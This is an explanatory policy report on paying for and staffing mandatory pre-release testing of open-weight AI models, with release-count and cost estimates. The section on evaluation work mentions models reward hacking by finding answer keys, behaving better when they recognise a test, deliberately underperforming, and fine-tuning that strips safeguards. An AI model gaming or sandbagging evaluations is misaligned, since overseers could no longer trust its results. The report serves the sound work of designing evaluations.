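# Paying for and staffing mandatory pre-release evaluation of open-weight AI models

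## What is mandatory pre-release evaluation, and why is paying for it a problem of its own?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta have all published such models, usually free of charge. Mandatory pre-release evaluation would legally require the developer of a powerful model to let an outside evaluator test it for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before publication. As of December 2026, no US federal law requires this, though several bills in Congress would require it for advanced models. Any such law needs people to do the testing and money to pay them, so a lack of funding could delay a model's release.

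### Why open weights call for testing beforehand

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. When a company hosts a model, the file stays on the company's servers, and users send in text and get text back. Publishing the weights means putting the file itself online. Under the definition in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news-agency report, the developer need not publish the training data, the full code or the training process. An outsider can thus run and alter an open-weight model while knowing little about how the developer made it.

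A developer that hosts its model keeps control of it after release, and a government can use that control. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes both steps.

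A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are published, because deleting the file from its own page does not affect the copies on other people's machines. A host can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model outside those controls and can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. If an evaluator finds a serious flaw a week after a hosted launch, the company can patch the model for every user at once. With an open-weight model, the developer can release a better version, but the flawed one stays in circulation.

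This argument has limits. Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo what people have already done with it, and a model too weak to do serious harm does not need to be recalled. Open models did not yet match the most advanced US models last August, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The case for testing open models before publication gets stronger as they catch up.

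### Agreements, mandates and licences

Under a voluntary testing agreement, a company chooses to give evaluators access to a model before launch. It can withhold a model from them, launch before the evaluators finish, or leave the agreement. An evaluation mandate legally bars the developer from publishing a covered release until the evaluation has taken place or the time allowed for it has run out. A licence goes further because the developer needs permission to publish, which the authority can refuse after a bad result.

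OpenAI proposed mandatory evaluation without licensing in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision reading of the company's blueprint for a federal law, points out that the government's evaluation would be compulsory but the evaluator could not block deployment. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Eight days later Anthropic published a proposal modelled on aviation regulation, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. For open weights, only the power to block would be useful, because a release cannot be reversed once the weights are public.

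### What is in force in December 2026

The US government still tests models under agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The centre, then called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that the centre had already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The evaluations include attacking the model as an adversary would and testing how to get around its safety systems.

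On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under Section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models.

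The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News reported on the delay. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Public knowledge of the framework comes from unnamed people who have seen it or heard it described. They told the Wall Street Journal that it asks for submissions only from makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Dahlkamp and colleagues heard from three people that open-weight models are exempt. Xinhua adds that an exempt model might face review later if its capabilities jumped. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were also largely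 left out of the preview that the big companies got.

In the newest commitment, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledge is voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledge adds a date to part of a September accord that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as self-regulation. Meta and Nvidia both publish open weights, so the pledge includes open-weight developers, but no release has to wait for an auditor's report.

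Outside Washington, California's SB 53 is in force and carries penalties, but it is mainly a disclosure law. In the European Union, duties on providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025 (Settra, 2026, *The Framework Newsletter 4.28.2026*), but they leave pre-release testing to the developer. China's 2023 rules come closer to a mandate, requiring security assessments and official filings for generative AI services that could sway public opinion. Carvao stresses how closely that system is tied to control of information. Because the Chinese rules apply to public-facing services, they are a poor guide to what would happen if a government had to test weights for hacking or biological risks before anyone uploaded them.

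### Is approval already required in practice?

The US has no formal licensing system for AI models. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalize what the administration already does. Conner likewise calls the current arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

A good deal of evidence supports this for the strongest closed models. In June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. In July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the voluntary review would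 be risky. Their view is understandable, since the government had just shown in the Anthropic episode that it could force a hosted model offline within days of launch.

A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves private companies' releases, and section 3(c) of the order supports the denial as a matter of law. The two accounts are compatible, because a company with no legal duty to ask for approval can still decide that it had better ask. For a handful of closed US models, approval therefore looks close to a requirement in practice, at least at times.

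None of this evidence concerns open-weight models. The reported framework exempts them, and the known interventions all relied on a company's control over who could use its servers. A developer in Hangzhou or Paris who releases model weights has even less reason to wait for the US government. A mandate for open-weight models would be new, and its evaluator would need money and staff for work the present framework does not cover.

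### Two ways to pay

One source of money is a user fee, which a regulated company pays towards the cost of the agency work it triggers or benefits from. US drug companies have helped to pay for the review of their products in this way since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. User fees are attractive because the companies that want a quick answer pay for it, and because income can rise with the workload if developers pay for each model they submit. But the evaluator then depends on the companies it evaluates, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Fees can also keep small firms out. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup meets as it enters the frontier tier, and argues that whether such rules protect innovation or entrench incumbents depends on the threshold and on who bears the cost.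 Fees may be especially difficult for open-weight developers, since they give their models away.

The alternative is an appropriation, money that a legislature grants to an agency from general taxation, usually year by year. The developer pays nothing, whether it is a university group or a trillion-dollar company, and the evaluator does not depend on the industry's goodwill to pay its staff. But legislators set the sum before anyone knows how many models will need evaluation, and they can cut it for reasons unrelated to AI. The June order, for example, gives several agencies new tasks without guaranteeing money for them. It creates no fee and makes all the work "subject to the availability of appropriations".

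Public money does not guarantee independence either. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, as the Associated Press found in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

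A legislature can combine fees with appropriations, as the US does for drug review. Neither will fund the auditors due by 31 December, because each company will hire its own.

### Why capacity sets the delay

Under a voluntary agreement, a shortage of evaluators means that some models are skipped or tested less, and the company still launches on schedule. Under a mandate, the developer cannot publish until the evaluator has finished. The delay is the time the model waits for a free team plus the time the test takes, and both depend on how many evaluators there are and what equipment they have.

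Suppose one team needs four weeks to test each model, so it can test 13 a year, and developers submit 15 a year. After two years, four models are left over, and the next one to arrive waits 16 weeks for testing to start. That model may be no more dangerous, and no harder to test, than one that was tested immediately two years earlier. Adding a second team would clear the queue in a little over four months.

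Sixteen weeks is a long time in this industry. Carvao quotes Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, asking for reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks", and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warning of innovation moving "at the speed of Washington". Even the June order's 30 days would fit a four-week test only if the team began almost immediately.

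A legislature could cap the wait, as OpenAI's blueprint does, by letting the developer release the model when the deadline passes. The shortage then leads to models being released untested rather than late. In Khan's words, the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". This may be tolerable for a hosted model, since the evaluator can finish after launch and the company can still patch or withdraw the model. Open weights can't be recalled once released, so a missed deadline removes the only chance to act on the result in time. An understaffed evaluator therefore does more damage under an open-weight mandate, whether the law delays late evaluations' releases or lets them proceed, and this strengthens the case for settling the funding in the same law.

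Funding would not immediately create the capacity to evaluate models, either. Khan notes that the government lacks the model access, up-to-date methods and talent that frontier evaluation needs, and that there is no agreed way to measure some of the risks in OpenAI's blueprint, such as loss of control. Khan thinks a government-run service could still be faster than a new market of private assessors at the current scale of roughly five frontier labs. But most of those labs keep their best models on their own servers, so an open-weight mandate would cover a different and probably longer list of developers. Several of the most prolific are in China.

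## How many open-weight releases would need evaluation each year?

A mandate covering ten of the best-known open-weight developers would probably require between 10 and 300 evaluations a year. The range is wide mainly because developers publish models in families, and a law can count each family once or count every file in it. Limiting which models the law covers, for example by setting a minimum amount of training computation, reduces the total further.

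Five of the ten developers are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. Mistral is French, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia are American. OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and publish weights only for smaller ones, the gpt-oss and Gemma families.

### What counts as one release?

The number of releases depends heavily on whether each generation or each individual model counts as one. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open-model projects, lists four generations of Meta's Llama and 70 Meta models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face's own small-model team had 77 models there, in lines such as SmolLM and SmolVLM.

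The number of releases grows because developers publish each model family in several sizes and versions. A family with four sizes, each released as a base model and a chat model, has eight uploads, or 16 if the developer adds a compressed copy of each. An evaluator would learn little from testing the compressed copies separately. Testing only the largest chat model might be enough to assess dangerous capabilities, but it would provide less information about the safeguards on the other versions.

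A law could instead count training runs, as the research institute Epoch AI does in its model data. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) concedes that some of these variants could be significant in their own right. R1 was, since the extra training turned V3 into a model that reasons at length before answering. Under a rule based on training runs, DeepSeek could have released R1 without a new evaluation if V3 had already been evaluated.

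Updates raise the same difficulty. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) lists both DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813, a snapshot dated 13 August 2026, and V4.1-Flash, a smaller model from 10 September. A law that exempted snapshots would give developers a reason to label big changes as snapshots, while one that covered every snapshot would make evaluators spend time on minor fixes.

The release date can be ambiguous too. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted product on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later. The later date matters for an open-weight mandate, and evaluators can use the weeks in between to test the model while the developer can still withdraw it.

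Outsiders also make derivative models by training someone else's weights further. Mistral's models were the basis for 57% of these derivatives at their peak in December 2023, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models. A mandate that covered derivatives would reach thousands of hobbyists and small firms, and no evaluator could keep up with them. The estimates below leave derivatives out.

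### Counting uploads and launches

Meta's 70 uploads average a little under 30 a year over the roughly two and a half years between the first Llama in February 2023 and the study's publication in September 2025. Ten developers publishing at that rate would produce nearly 300 uploads a year. Meta may not be typical. OpenAI has published only a handful of open models, while Qwen publishes many sizes and specialised versions.

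Counting launches gives a much smaller number. *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a personal data project, recorded 55 notable releases from January to July 2026, or about 94 a year at that pace. The list includes both open and closed models. If half are open-weight, that would be about 47 open releases a year.

The one-half share is an assumption. A third would give about 31, and two thirds would give about 63. Fifty launches a year, or five for each of the ten developers, is a reasonable working figure, though it may be somewhat low if the law also counts minor models.

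Meta's share of future launches is hard to predict. Llama models remain second in total downloads, at 476 million, but *The ATOM Report* finds that their share of use on inference platforms, which run models for paying customers, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August as Chinese models replaced them. If Meta now keeps its strongest models on its own servers, as OpenAI and Google do, a mandate limited to frontier models would not cover any smaller models it releases openly.

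Use of open models is far more concentrated than their publication. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of the traffic that *The ATOM Report* measured in June 2025. This is an argument for a narrow mandate, because evaluating a few flagship models well would cover most of what people run. The argument is weaker for the gravest risks, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model, even an unpopular one.

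### Training computation

The simplest test of whether a rule covers a model is the number of arithmetic operations the developer used to train it. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

For a language model, a standard estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

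where a token is a short piece of text and the active parameters are those the model uses for each token. Many recent open models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of the network at a time. They therefore need much less computation than their total size suggests.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. To reach the threshold, the extra training for R1 would have had to use about twice as much computation as V3's training. So V3 and R1, the two models that dominated OpenRouter in mid-2025, probably both fell below it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is less capable than R1 but was well above the threshold, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, because it uses all its parameters for every token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about 5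 billion parameters for each token and would have needed more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU threshold.

V3 dates from December 2024, and newer models are bigger. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If training computation for DeepSeek's flagship models had grown at that rate since V3, it would have passed 10²⁵ operations in the autumn of 2025 and would pass 10²⁶ in early 2027. On this estimate, the EU test covers many of the large open models published in 2026, and the FRONTIER Act's test covers few or none. Slower growth is quite possible, because Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips.

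In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that there would be about 10 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 (plausibly 10 to 80) by the start of 2027. That implies roughly 20 new ones during 2026, open and closed combined. The first model above this threshold was xAI's Grok-3, a closed model released in February 2025. The most widely used open models have needed far less compute, so zero to five open-weight releases a year above the threshold seems a fair guess.

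If half of the ten developers train flagship models above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and those five each publish two to four versions a year, the threshold would cover 10 to 20 releases annually. Google and OpenAI would probably not be among the five, because their open models are small.

This test is hard to apply because some developers don't disclose the figures it needs. Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models in 2023 but had estimates of training computation for only 44. Anyone can read an open-weight model's number of parameters from its file, but the file doesn't show how many tokens the developer used or how much later training the model got by trial and error, which can take a lot of computation. A regulator would have to ask the developer for this information, and a developer in China might not provide it.

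### The FRONTIER Act's size tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The July text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), starts with the 10²⁶ threshold and then sorts developers by size. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Both figures include affiliated companies.

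The duties grow with the developer's size. According to *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), every frontier developer must publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before or when deploying it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. Only very large developers must retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator licensed by the government, to assess their safeguards continuously. None of these duties is a government test of each release, but a law requiring one could use the same thresholds.

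DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax would almost certainly fall below the upper tier, since none has revenue on the scale of $5 billion in three years. The Qwen team would easily meet the revenue threshold because Alibaba's sales count. The lower tier is less clear. DeepSeek shares an owner with the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count towards the $50 million, but it is uncertain whether DeepSeek has spent $1 billion. The bill also counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", and a Chinese company could argue that this excludes money spent entirely within China.

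A company's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its open-weight models are, because a small company's weights can do as much harm as Alibaba's if the models are equally capable. Size tiers make more sense for deciding which companies can afford a fee or the cost of paperwork.

Two details of the July text could raise the count. The bill gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer that launched a hosted model and later published its weights could have to report on it twice. Kimi K3 was released this way, though it would count only if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The bill also adds the computation of the original training run to that of any later modification. Under a literal reading, a startup that slightly adjusted someone else's 10²⁶-operation model might have a frontier model of its own.

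The bill could also miss more models over time because the regulator may raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computation, and only Congress could then bring those models back under the law. However, the regulator might need to raise the thresholds to keep its workload manageable, since Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030.

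Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues say the revision still relies on IVOs, but it may change the July thresholds.

### Measured capability

A law could cover any model that performs above a certain level on standard tests, whatever it cost to train. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a combined index of test results. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

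The number of releases needing evaluation depends heavily on the capability threshold set by law. If the law covered every open model at least as good as the best closed model of six months earlier, the leading open models would usually qualify. If five developers each published two such models a year, evaluators would have 10 to test. If the cutoff were three months instead, an open model that trailed the best closed model by the average lag would be exempt, and the count could fall almost to zero.

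This test fits the purpose of a mandate best, because it would cover an efficient model like R1 that a computation threshold misses. But someone has to measure the model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. Standard benchmarks are cheap enough for developers to run themselves, but a developer that wanted to avoid evaluation could train its model to score poorly on them. General ability is also an imperfect guide to specific dangers, since a small model trained on virology data might rank low overall and still need testing.

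The estimates for each rule are as follows.

| Rule | Open-weight releases a year | Which of the ten it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every upload | About 300 | None |
| One per launch | About 50 | None |
| More than 10²⁵ operations (EU) | 10–20 | OpenAI, Google and other makers of small or sparse models |
| More than 10²⁶ operations (FRONTIER Act) | 0–5 | Most, perhaps all |
| 10²⁶ operations and a large developer | 0–5 | Most, including any lab that has spent under $1 billion |
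| 10²⁶ operations and a very large developer | 0–3 | DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and perhaps others |
| Very large developer, with no computation test | About 25 | DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax |
| As capable as the best closed model of six months earlier | About 10 | Makers of small models |

The 25 in the second-to-last row comes from assuming that Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia all meet the spending test and each release five open models a year. Many of those models would be small enough to run on a laptop, so evaluators would spend much of their time on low-risk work, and the rule would not cover DeepSeek.

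### Is the pace rising, and do releases bunch together?

The number of releases has grown quickly, though the growth may be slowing. *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* reports one release every 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 days in 2024 and 4.3 days in 2025, which implies about 21, 55 and 85 releases a year. The 2026 pace of 94 is only about a tenth higher than in 2025. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tracks 288 open and closed models from 25 organisations, also shows that releases accelerated markedly from the second quarter of 2024.

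A fixed computation threshold would make the workload grow faster than the number of releases, because the typical model gets bigger each year. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations will triple during 2026. A relative threshold would avoid much of this growth. If the law covered only models trained with more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run, 11 notable models, open and closed together, would qualify in 2030 under Epoch AI's middle scenario. The largest run Epoch AI knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold would currently be about 5 × 10²⁵.

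Launches would arrive unevenly even if the yearly total held steady. If 50 launches fell at random across the year, about 20 weeks would have none and about four would have three or more. Real launches are probably more bunched, because developers react to one another and avoid holidays. The bunching is much greater if each upload is counted separately, since Meta's 70 models came in four generations, an average of more than 17 each. An evaluator staffed for the average week would therefore have a backlog several times a year.

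For planning, a sensible low figure is 10 evaluations a year, which assumes that the law covers only open models close to the frontier. The FRONTIER Act's threshold might produce fewer, or even none, but if there were none, no evaluators would be needed. The middle figure is 50, which assumes one evaluation for each launch by the ten developers. The high figure is 300, which assumes that the law treats every size and version as a separate release.

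## What does one evaluation take in people, time and computing?

A light evaluation of an open-weight model would probably take a team of five two or three weeks and cost about $100,000. A full evaluation would add expert testing, a trial with human participants and a serious attempt to make the model more dangerous. It would probably take eight to 16 team-weeks and cost between $600,000 and $3 million. These estimates are based on a few reported durations and some assumed prices.

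METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, gives the most detailed account of the routine work. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks. The measurement uses mostly software tasks and includes no biology tasks or safeguard tests, so a mandated evaluation would take longer.

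### Setup and access

METR begins by getting the model to run and learning how it behaves. If the model is unpublished, METR has to set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. METR runs published open-weight models through a hosting company, and looks for one that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, because METR's test tasks are private.

Before release no outside company hosts the model, so either the developer hosts it for the evaluator or the evaluator gets a copy of the weights. Relying on the developer's servers can waste a lot of time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists very low limits on the number of requests, bugs that appear only after hours of testing, and developers who switch to a weaker version of the model when their servers are busy. Some developers also update the model partway through the evaluation, which invalidates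 the earlier results.

An evaluator with its own copy of the model avoids most of these problems but needs the hardware to run it. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has only 640, so the evaluator needs at least two servers, or newer chips with more memory. Renting four eight-chip servers for two weeks would cost about $32,000 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, which is affordable. The tighter limit at this stage is the time engineers need to get an unfamiliar model working properly.

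### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. A model can answer thousands of questions in a few hours, so running an existing benchmark is usually the fastest part of an evaluation.

Building a benchmark takes much longer than running one. The company Scale AI and the US testing centre announced a partnership in February 2025, and their first benchmark, DualChem, appeared 20 months later, in October 2026. Some of that time presumably went on choosing a subject and agreeing how to work together. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Experts chose the questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale then ran about 30 models through the benchmark.

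The evaluator also has to keep its questions secret, because a model that has trained on them will score well without being more capable. If the questions leak, the evaluator has to write new ones. Scale AI has argued that building testing infrastructure inside government would be "costly and time-consuming". Scale sells testing, so it stands to benefit from that conclusion, though the slow arrival of DualChem gives the claim some support.

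### Agent tasks

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to do a task in many steps. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses the software that connects it to its tools. This matters because a capable model can fail for trivial reasons, such as misreading a command's format, and an evaluator who missed the cause would report that the model was safer than it is.

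METR then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs take a day, but METR has to restart some of them when the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty.

Reading the results takes skilled people. Models sometimes get a high score by cheating, for example by finding the answer key. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people then review them. If the checks flagged 100 of 1,000 runs and two reviewers each spent half an hour on every flagged run, the reviews would take 100 hours, or half a week for a team of five doing nothing else.

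METR lacks the capacity to measure every model, so it skips some, which an evaluator under a mandate couldn't do. Its list of unmeasured recent models has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers attack a model to find out what harm it could help with and how easily its safeguards fail. In biology, specialists question the model and judge whether its answers would solve problems that normally stop a novice. In cybersecurity, experienced hackers test how far the model can get into a practice network.

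People with these skills are scarce. Brundage and colleagues describe a small group of specialised private evaluators, including SecureBio in biology and Irregular in cybersecurity, and a few government bodies such as the US centre and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). More computing power can't replace a virologist who is busy evaluating another model. Hiring four specialists in each field for three weeks would cost $144,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, if they were available.

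Testing has no obvious stopping point. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. A fourth week of testing might reveal something the first three missed, so the evaluator has to set a time budget and accept some uncertainty.

### Comparison with human performance

A model's score of 60% on a hard test means little unless the evaluator knows how well people do on it. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It can reuse these results for every model. In its 2025 study of its own open-weight release, OpenAI had no human results for its hacking tests and relied on its expectation that a professional could solve most of them.

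A human trial instead measures how much better people do with the model's help. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. With Fable 5, people took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Such a trial provides little evidence about models it didn't include, so the evaluator may have to repeat it for each important release.

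The cost depends mainly on how many people the trial needs. Suppose a share p₁ of participants succeed without the model and a share p₂ succeed with it. A standard estimate of the number needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial would need about 78 people per group if the model raised success from 20% to 40%. Paying all 156 for eight hours at an assumed $50 an hour would cost about $62,000. If the model raised success from 5% to 10%, the trial would need about 430 people per group and cost roughly $345,000 at the same rate. Novices rarely succeed at the most dangerous tasks, so the trials that matter most are also the most expensive. Recruitment, supervision and laboratory space would add to the cost, and finding hundreds of suitable people could take longer than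 the trial itself.

### Analysis and report

Before reporting, the evaluator has to decide whether the results reflect what the model can do. A model may recognise a test and behave better during it, which METR's staff consider a serious problem for predicting behaviour in ordinary use. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it used another AI model to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, as METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August explains. The speed of the evaluation then depends partly on how quickly the developer replies.

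A developer's confidentiality rights can add another round of work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR then had to describe what was missing without revealing it. An open-weight developer has less to keep confidential about a model it is about to publish, but it may still want to protect its training data and methods.

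### The extra work that open weights require

An evaluator can test a hosted model in roughly the form users will get, but for an open-weight model must also judge what others could turn it into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model.

OpenAI tried this before publishing gpt-oss, using a two-part method that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning.

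The first removes the safeguards. The researchers trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. Its scores on general tests held up. The training settings needed only mild adjustment, so an evaluator could do this for every covered release.

The second part is making the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field, which is much harder. For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and assembled specialist questions, some of which they created by having another model insert errors into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system. An evaluator would need the expertise to build some of the biology data, which the researchers note a novice would probably lack.

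Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but they don't say what OpenAI spent. A bigger model could cost more, since the same amount of training would take about seven times as much computation for V3 as for gpt-oss-120b. At least five people worked on the study, counting only its authors. SecureBio ran further biology tests with them, and OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results.

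The retrained model scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model on almost every biology test, and the safety group concluded that it did not reach the company's "High" danger level in either field. That finding is persuasive partly because OpenAI used its best training methods. A government team with weaker methods might get the same result because it had failed to bring out what the model could do, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

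Evaluators of an open-weight model also need to compare it with other open models, because a release adds little danger if an equally capable model is already online. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Qwen, and found that on most biology tests at least one of them scored about as well. But they didn't retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Retraining three of them as well would take four sets of training runs instead of one. Parts of the comparison were also out of date when it was published, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

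However much the evaluator spends, a result that is accurate on the day of publication may be too reassuring two years later, because methods for retraining the same weights improve after release. The evaluator can allow for this by requiring a margin below the danger level, but nobody knows how large it should be.

### How long have real evaluations taken?

Outside testers have usually had much less time than these steps require. Brundage and colleagues report that testers rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, while certification in aviation or nuclear power takes months. They call the lack of time and resources perhaps the biggest barrier to rigorous testing. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators and would benefit from longer access, but what they report is consistent with METR's account of how long its routine tests take.

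The US centre and UK AISI have had deeper access than most evaluators when testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. But Brundage and colleagues know of no outside test, by these institutes or by private evaluators, that used more than the following: the developer's interface, some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions that don't refuse requests, the company's assurances on specific points and one staff interview. That would not be enough to test malicious fine-tuning, which requires the weights or a way to train the model on the developer's machines.

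Evaluations done after release show how long the work takes without a launch deadline. METR added a result for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, 13 days after the model came out. Its results for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 took about six weeks and six months respectively. The US centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek's V3.1 on 30 September 2025, also about six weeks after release. These intervals are upper limits on how long the work took, because they include any time when nobody was working on the evaluation. The Kimi figure is probably the closest to the time an uninterrupted test takes, and it matches METR's one to two weeks.

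### Why costs are rising

Evaluators need longer tasks as models improve, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

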